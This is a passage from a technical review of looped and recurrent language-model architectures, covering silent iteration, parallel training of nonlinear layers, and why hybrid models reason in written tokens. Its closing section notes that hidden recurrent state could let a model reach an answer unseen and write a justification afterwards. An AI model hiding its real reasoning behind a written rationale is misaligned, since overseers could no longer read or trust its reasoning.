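The repaired 370-million-parameter model averaged about two passes per token and had a perplexity of 12.30, better than the 12.72 of an ordinary model that ran the same number of layers once. The 140-million-parameter model averaged 2.15 passes and did worse than the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 16.45 compared with 15.80. The repair applies only to pure Mamba models, because in a hybrid the skipped passes also leave gaps in the attention cache.

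The states of the later passes became misleading as soon as they missed some of their inputs, which is almost the opposite of the hope for self-iteration expressed in the survey.

### Other linear layers in the loop

The choice of layer affects how well a loop works. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and ran the layers of each looped model four times:

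| Layers | Looped? | Perplexity | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | no | 13.14 | 51.3% |
| Attention | yes | 11.92 | 56.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 12.06 | 55.7% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | yes | 12.13 | 55.5% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 12.78 | 53.9% |
| DeltaNet | yes | 14.16 | 50.1% |
| One attention layer to four gated DeltaNet layers | yes | 11.43 | 58.7% |

RetNet, an older linear design whose state fades at a constant rate, did not finish training because its learning signal grew out of control. Deng and colleagues attribute gated DeltaNet's stability to its gates, which let it forget old content, and its delta rule, which limits the size of each write. Mamba-2 has only the gates and DeltaNet mainly the delta rule, and both trained less smoothly than gated DeltaNet.

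The table shows that most of these linear layers can replace attention in a loop with little loss in quality. It doesn't show how much looping helps them, because it includes no gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 model without a loop. The results at 1.3 billion parameters are also inconsistent. Looped gated DeltaNet has a perplexity of 9.75 in one of the paper's tables, better than the looped transformer's 9.87, but 10.02 in another, which would make it worse.

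A separate experiment did vary the number of passes. The model reads a list of bits and five variables that each hold a position in the list, then a series of swaps between the variables. After each swap, it must name the bit at variable a's position. The list and the series grow together, from 8 bits and 8 swaps to 256 of each. A four-layer model that combined gated DeltaNet with attention over a short window mastered 32 swaps with up to four passes and 128 with eight. The looped transformer never mastered more than 64 swaps with any number of passes.

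Eight passes clearly helped the first model. But the longer problems require more memory as well as more swaps, so the result cannot show whether looping improved the model's memory or its ability to handle swaps.

Deng and colleagues' explanation of the benefit is closer to the survey's idea than their experiments are. They argue that $T$ passes multiply the old state by $T$ different matrices at each token, as in DeltaProduct. This would be correct if all the passes updated one shared state. But in their definition of the architecture, each pass runs over the whole text before the next begins. Each pass therefore has its own state, as in CHASE, and the matrices act on different states. The loop still adds depth, but by stacking layers rather than by revising one state several times.

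### Iterating until the output settles

In the models so far, the designer chooses the number of passes. Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Language Models are RNNs*, instead let a state-space model iterate until its output stops changing. Each token has an additional vector $z_t$, which starts at zero. In the notation used here, iteration $r$ computes

$$S_t^{(r)} = A(z_t^{(r-1)}, x_t)\, S_{t-1}^{(r)} + b(z_t^{(r-1)}, x_t)$$

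$$z_t^{(r)} = f(z_t^{(r-1)}, S_t^{(r)}, x_t)$$

Both equations include the token's input $x_t$, so this is a layer loop that also receives the token's original content at each iteration. When the model generates text, it finishes iterating on one token before it moves to the next. Each iteration starts from the same earlier state, $S_{t-1}$, and replaces the previous attempt at $S_t$. The vector $z_t$ carries progress from one iteration to the next, while the memory receives a single update per token, which the model revises until it is satisfactory.

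Schöne and colleagues prove that the revision makes that single update from token to token nonlinear, as in an LSTM. Once $z_t$ has settled, it depends on the earlier state $S_{t-1}$, so the matrix $A(z_t, x_t)$ that multiplies $S_{t-1}$ also depends on $S_{t-1}$, as in a feedback step. Unlike a loop with a fixed number of passes, this one can run longer on longer texts, so its serial depth has no fixed limit.

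During training, the model iterates on all the tokens together and uses a parallel scan within each iteration. This is faster than running a nonlinear network one token at a time if the model needs only a few iterations.

Schöne and colleagues tested the model on tracking rearrangements of five objects. An ordinary Mamba-2 needed 16 layers to follow 32 rearrangements and failed on longer series. The iterating version, also trained on series of 32, could follow up to 128 by iterating more. Unlike the truncated models of Yu and colleagues, it could therefore change its number of steps after training. This was probably possible because it was trained to reach a stable output, which further iterations change little.

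In another test, each series had 256 steps. About a tenth were hard rearrangements, and the rest needed only simple tracking. Models limited to at most eight iterations during training, but not afterward, also learned to handle series in which half of the steps were hard, while ordinary Mamba-2 models did no better than chance. A conventional nonlinear network would have needed 256 sequential steps for each series.

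The largest language models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 207 billion tokens. The ordinary Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 8.28. The iterating version reached 7.97 with about five iterations and 7.70 when the last part of training used about 28. Iterating also raised the average on seven benchmarks from 55.3% to 56.2%. At 130 million parameters, perplexity improved slightly, from 13.05 to 12.86, but the benchmark average fell from 42.2% to 42.0%.

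The models were trained on the same amount of text, but those with more iterations used more computation because each iteration runs the whole stack again. Schöne and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the extra computation to help only on the rare parts of language that require tracking. The rearrangement results are the more convincing part of the paper, because in those tests the iterations gave Mamba-2 an ability it otherwise lacked.

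### Mamba-2 in a tiny puzzle solver

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and apply it to a new grid. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a transformer with about 7 million parameters that does well on these puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer.

The model keeps two sets of vectors, $z_L$ for detailed work and $z_H$ for the developing answer. With $e$ as the encoded puzzle, it repeats two updates:

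$$z_L \leftarrow f(z_L,\ z_H + e), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f(z_H,\ z_L)$$

It makes the first update four to six times, then the second once, and runs this cycle three times. The function $f$ is the same small stack of layers throughout.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, replaced the attention-only stack with two Mamba-2 layers, an attention layer and a feedforward layer. They kept the loop and matched the number of parameters, with 6.86 million in their version and 6.83 million in the original:

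| Test | Original | With Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first answer correct | 40.75% | 40.50% |
| ARC-AGI-1, one of two answers correct | 43.88% | 45.88% |
| Difficult Sudoku | 72.2% | 66.5% |
| Mazes of 30 × 30 squares | 60.8% | 80.6% |

The two-point gain on ARC-AGI-1 is about eight puzzles out of 400. Both models run on hundreds of altered copies of each puzzle and choose answers by vote, and the gain comes from a wider range of candidate answers. The maze scores are unreliable, because accuracy varied between 6% and 85% across copies of a model saved during training. Overall, Mamba-2 layers performed about as well as attention inside the loop.

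This experiment compares two kinds of layer within the same loop, so it does not measure how much the loop contributes. Each step repeats the layers, and the encoded puzzle enters every detailed update. Only the two sets of vectors pass from one cycle to the next, while the Mamba-2 state runs along the squares of the grid within a cycle.

Wang and Reid leave for later work the question of whether updates to the Mamba-2 state could perform the iteration, which might make the outer loop unnecessary. This is nearly the survey's proposal, and Wang and Reid present their own result only as a first step towards testing it.

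### A fixed memory and a changing workspace

BDH-CQ, a system from the company Pathway, comes closest to reasoning from what a recurrent memory holds. As Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe it, the model reads the example pairs of an ARC puzzle one after another and updates its memory $S$ with each. After $K$ examples it encodes the new grid $x$ together with the memory into a workspace $H_0$, and then iterates:

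$$H_{r+1} = F(H_r,\ S_K)$$

The memory stays fixed during the iterations, and the grid does not appear in the equation again. After the last iteration, the model decodes the answer from the workspace alone.

The design resembles the earlier example of a pointer moving through a table, with the memory as the table and the workspace as the pointer. Engdahl and colleagues describe the steps as recurrence over the model's depth, which makes them a layer loop. But if the memory and the workspace together count as the hidden state, the published equation also meets the strict standard for an input-free update, because nothing else in it differs between questions. Even then, the model needs a second state for its reasoning, and the state it built while reading does not change.

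The system has 150 million parameters and solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%, with two attempts at each. Engdahl and colleagues compute a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, before an 80% price cut. Two co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the system's score without access to the weights.

Engdahl and colleagues also trained a version with varying amounts of latent computation, so that users could choose the amount after training. It scored 21% at low effort, 27% at medium and 29.5% at high, solving 34 more puzzles at high effort than at low. In another comparison, the system solved 118 puzzles at its standard setting and 111 at its minimum. The standard setting used three times as much computation, and the difference could easily be chance.

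These scores do not show whether more iterations help most on puzzles that need longer chains of steps. The paper includes puzzles of graded difficulty, but it varies their size, not the number of iterations. When the system had to sort coloured bars, it was almost always right with up to five bars, but it solved only 1 of 24 cases with eight. When one of the examples also had eight bars, it solved 13 of 24. The failures with eight bars were therefore partly failures to infer the rule from the examples, before the latent steps began.

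Running the ordering puzzles at all three effort levels would directly test whether each iteration extends a chain of reasoning. If it does, extra effort should matter little on puzzles with three bars and much more on puzzles with eight. Pathway has kept the exact update rules and the training recipe secret, so for now only Pathway can check what changes in the workspace from one step to the next.

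## Why current recurrent language models reason in written tokens

BDH-CQ iterates silently on grid puzzles, but hybrid language models that attempt competition mathematics write out their reasoning as tokens. Their use of tokens is only weak evidence against silent iteration, because released models may lack a method either because researchers tried it and it failed or because nobody trained a model for it or tested it. The closest to a published failure is Herel and Mikolov's small LSTM, which predicted text no better with placeholders, but they measured average prediction, not reasoning. If a developer tried blank steps in a large model and abandoned them, they may never have published the result.

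### A step that ordinary training leaves out

During pre-training, a recurrent language model updates its state once per token and has to predict the next token immediately. It never runs without input tokens, so it isn't trained to compute during such a pause, or even to keep its state usable until the pause ends.

Later training usually doesn't fill this gap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *M1*, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters, 22 Mamba layers and 6 attention layers. They started from a transformer, replaced most of its attention layers, and trained the new model to match the original's probabilities for each next token. They then trained it on written solutions, including 8 billion tokens of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and from models trained on R1's output. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight attempts at each problem and training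 made the better ones more likely. Even this last stage can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. M1 can choose which token to write next, but it can't update its state again without writing one.

A run of identical placeholders would put such a model in an unfamiliar situation. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) shows that unfamiliar states can harm a model's predictions even when the input is ordinary text. Mamba models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens made worse predictions when they read past that length. In a Mamba-2 with 130 million parameters, the spread of the numbers in the state nearly doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

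Buitrago Ruiz and Gu think the models overfit to the states that arise early in a text, when the memory has just started to fill. They repaired the models by training them briefly on passages that began with a state left over from a different text. About 500 extra training steps, or 0.1% of the original training, extended the usable length from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000. Starting from random numbers was less effective, because the starting states had to resemble those that a long text produces. Large values in the state are not themselves the problem, since a repaired model had larger states at almost every position and still predicted well.

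Placeholders could cause the same problem. In a Mamba-2 layer, a long run of them pulls the state towards a value that depends only on the placeholder, and ordinary text may never produce that value. The repair took little training, which suggests that a model could also learn to handle these states with little training. But the repair only taught the models to handle the states they were given. To make a model do useful work during a pause, training would also have to include pauses and reward better answers after them.

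### Training nonlinear layers in parallel

Including blank steps in training adds little training time for a linear model, but only a nonlinear model can use them to extend its serial depth, and it must compute them one after another.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, offer a partial way out. They train nonlinear networks in parallel with Newton's method, which solves a hard equation through a series of linear approximations. For a text of $T$ tokens, the procedure is:

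1. Guess all the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$ at once.
2. Measure how far each guess is from obeying the update rule, $r_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - h_t$.
3. Approximate $f$ near the guesses by a linear function. With $J_t$ as the matrix of its slopes, the corrections obey $\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t$.
4. Compute all the corrections with a parallel scan, add them to the guesses, and repeat.

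The third step works because the corrections follow the same linear rule as the state of a Mamba layer. In the worst case the procedure needs one round per token, which would make it slower than running the network in order. For the LSTM and GRU variants that Danieli and colleagues designed, three rounds were always enough. Their software ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step version.

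They trained models with about 7 billion parameters and compared their perplexity:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 |
| LSTM variant | 9.16 |
| GRU variant | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

In a separate test of single layers, both nonlinear variants solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 and attention scored 51% and 53%, close to chance. Slow training is therefore no longer enough reason to rule out nonlinear layers in a large model.

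The method is less promising for long silent computations. To reduce the computation needed to multiply the matrices $J_t$, Danieli and colleagues made each number in the GRU variant's state depend only on its own past value and the input. In the LSTM variant, the numbers interact only in pairs. Other layers mix the results afterwards, but a table and a pointer stored in the same recurrent layer could not interact within that layer during blank steps.

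The fast convergence is also a reason for caution, because a network whose states can all be reproduced in three scans is not using its nonlinear updates to carry out a long chain of dependent steps. A network that computed a new row of Rule 110 at every step should need many more scans. If three were enough at every length, they would provide the parallel shortcut that most researchers doubt exists. Newton's method may therefore work best for the networks that make the least use of serial depth. Danieli and colleagues warn that users must check convergence for each new design.

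A compromise would be to process the question in parallel and run only the silent steps one after another, but training would still require backpropagating through all of them.

### Networks that lose the problem

A network trained to take silent steps may still go wrong when it takes too many. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking". In one of their tasks, the network had to give the parity of a string of bits up to each position. Their basic network encodes the whole string into a state with 400 numbers per bit, then applies the same block of layers to this state repeatedly. It receives no further input, so these passes are strictly blank steps, but its state grows with the problem, unlike a language model's hidden state.

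The basic network was trained on 32-bit strings with up to 30 passes. Networks of this kind can solve somewhat larger problems than they were trained on, such as 48-bit strings, by making more passes. This is direct evidence that a nonlinear network can benefit from input-free steps. But accuracy collapsed with many more passes, and the basic network solved none of the 512-bit strings.

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They gave the network the original problem again at every pass, which turns blank steps into replay steps. They also changed the training so that the network ran for a random number of passes, then had to reach the right answer within a random number of further passes. This discourages routines that only work at a particular pass, such as the fifth. With both changes, the network solved over 97% of the 512-bit strings after about 200 passes. It needs about a hundred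 just to carry information from one end of the string to the other, because each layer sees only neighbouring positions. Replay without the new training reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many passes. The new training without replay solved only a handful of strings.

The results on mazes were similar. After training on mazes 9 squares wide, networks with both changes solved 97% of mazes 59 squares wide, those with replay alone solved 83%, and every version without replay failed.

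With 400 numbers per bit, the basic network had more than enough room to store a copy of the problem. Bansal and colleagues suspect that imperfect training lets the information get lost or distorted over many passes. Repeating the input may also stabilize the state, since the states of networks with replay settled while those of the others changed more and more. In one test, the researchers let a network with replay solve a maze, then set its whole state to zero, and it solved the maze again. When they gave it the state from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze in its input. A network that takes blank steps can't recover the question from its input, so it must keep the question in its state for as long as it reasons.

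Even replaying the input doesn't guarantee a stable answer. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) studies EqR, a small model that solves mazes and Sudoku puzzles by updating its state hundreds of times, with the puzzle as input each time. In 14.7% of the mazes, the state was still changing at the end of the run. In 83.0% of these cases, the answer changed at least once during the last 64 updates. Some states cycled, so the answer alternated between right and wrong.

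Inui and colleagues therefore averaged the model's outputs over all steps to get the answer, and retrained only the layers that produce those outputs. Among the mazes with a moving state, the share with changing answers fell to 24.5%, and the share with a steady correct answer rose from 16.3% to 51.7%. On Sudoku, the same change mostly replaced changing answers with steady wrong ones. Training the whole model with averaging from the start improved results on both tasks. Training can therefore reduce drift, but the successful methods so far have kept supplying the puzzle to the model.

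### Why writing a token is a useful kind of step

A recurrent model that writes its reasoning also makes extra updates, but each update takes the token the model just wrote as input. This feedback gives even a linear model a chain of nonlinear operations that grows as it writes.

A written token carries far less information than a fed-back vector, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but this coarseness is an advantage over long runs. Small errors in the vector disappear whenever they are too small to change which token the model picks. (The hidden state can still drift, because the model doesn't round it to a token.)

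It is also much easier to train a model to reason with written steps than with feedback vectors. Every token of a written solution is available at the start of training, so a linear model can process the whole solution with parallel scans. When the model later writes its own solution, it generates the tokens in order and gets the additional serial depth. Feedback vectors aren't known in advance, so they have to be computed in order even during training. Textbooks, worked examples and the output of other models provide plenty of written steps to train on, whereas nobody has a collection of correct hidden states.

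In a hybrid model, the attention layers can read any earlier written step, so the model can store an intermediate result in the text and free its recurrent state for something else. A blank step gives the attention layers nothing useful to read unless the layers below have already stored information there.

These advantages explain why a developer would choose written reasoning without having first seen silent iteration fail.

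### How well hybrids reason in writing

Wang and colleagues compared M1 with a transformer half its size that had also learned from R1's reasoning. The transformer's base model had trained on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics, a large advantage over M1, whose whole training took fewer than 50 billion tokens. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model by Merrill and colleagues, allows a closer comparison. They trained it on long written reasoning, using nearly the same data as for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students.

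| Test | M1 | Transformer half its size | Olmo Hybrid | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| MATH | 81.7 | 83.9 | 93.8 | 94.4 |

The hybrids score slightly below the transformers on every test except MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Olmo Hybrid was ahead by 80.5% to 74.9%. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers brought no visible advantage in long mathematical reasoning, even though the hybrid can express computations that the transformer cannot. Merrill and colleagues expect that training data adapted to the hybrid would improve its results.

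They also found that the hybrid's scores fell sharply unless they switched off two optimisations in the software that runs the model. They suspect that one of the optimisations slightly alters the rounding, and that the differences build up as the recurrent layers update their states. Storing the states with higher precision brought the scores back to a similar level, which supports this explanation. Long runs of updates can therefore worsen a model's results even when every update has a proper token as its input.

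Merrill and colleagues then trained the reasoning model further to answer without writing out its reasoning first. Its score on AIME 2025 fell from 55.2% to 8.8%. The extra training may have changed other abilities too, but such a large drop suggests that the model's recurrent state does little to replace written reasoning when the model has not been trained to use it that way.

In practice, recurrence helps by reducing the compute needed to generate text. M1 generated text more than three times as fast as a transformer of the same size when it handled many problems at once. Wang and colleagues used the extra speed to generate more attempts. When M1 wrote 32 solutions and gave the most common answer, its score on AIME 2025 rose from 22.0% to 30.8%. With a fixed time limit, this method let it beat a smaller transformer. For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues estimated that a long run of reinforcement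 learning with texts of 32,000 tokens would take about 59,000 processor-hours with safer software settings, compared with 74,000 for Olmo 3. These savings weaken the case for silent steps, because a developer can use the saved compute to generate more or longer written solutions.

Purely recurrent models benefit less from a long chain of thought because they must store it in a fixed-size state. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the recurrent model Falcon Mamba scored 68.2% with 4,000 tokens but 4.7% with 32,000. Olmo Hybrid scored 86.4% at the longer length. The two models had different training data, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

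### A proof that hybrids can write less

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) compares how much written reasoning different architectures need for one artificial task. The model reads a string of $n$ bits and then a position $j$. It must answer yes if the bit at that position differs from the parity of the whole string, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. For the string 1011 and position 2, the parity is 1 and the second bit is 0, so the answer is yes.

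A hybrid with one gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing anything first. The DeltaNet layer updates the parity as the bits arrive. One attention layer then finds the position in the question, and the other retrieves the bit stored there.

A model with only attention layers has difficulty with parity. Steifer proves that if its depth and numerical precision are fixed, the amount it has to write to solve it grows at least as fast as some positive power of the input length. The exponent can be very small for a deep model, so the theorem doesn't imply that transformers need long solutions at realistic input lengths.

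A model with only gated DeltaNet layers has the opposite difficulty. The bit it needs is identified only after it has read the whole string, so its state must keep enough information to answer for every position. Across all strings of $n$ bits there are at least $2^{n-1}$ different sets of answers. A state with fewer than $n - 1$ bits must therefore be the same for two strings that need different answers at some position. When asked about that position, the model behaves identically on both strings and gets one of them wrong. Written tokens and blank steps can't prevent this, because both follow from the same state and the same question.

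Unlike the earlier comparison between hybrids and transformers in *Olmo Hybrid*, these limits don't depend on an unproven conjecture. In practice, the limit on recurrent models matters only if their state is too small for the input.

Steifer's hybrid needs fewer written steps because it does the serial work while reading, and it makes no additional updates after the question. The result supports using recurrence to shorten written reasoning, but not to replace it with extra updates that produce no tokens. The result is also theoretical, since Steifer trained no models to test whether they learn this solution or write less on ordinary problems.

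### What people can inspect

Written reasoning leaves a record that people can read, while silent iteration would leave only a series of changing numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures. But the written record can be incomplete, because a recurrent model's hidden state passes from one token to the next without appearing in the text. The model could reach an answer in that state and write a justification afterwards. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet examined how switching from a transformer to a hybrid affects safety.
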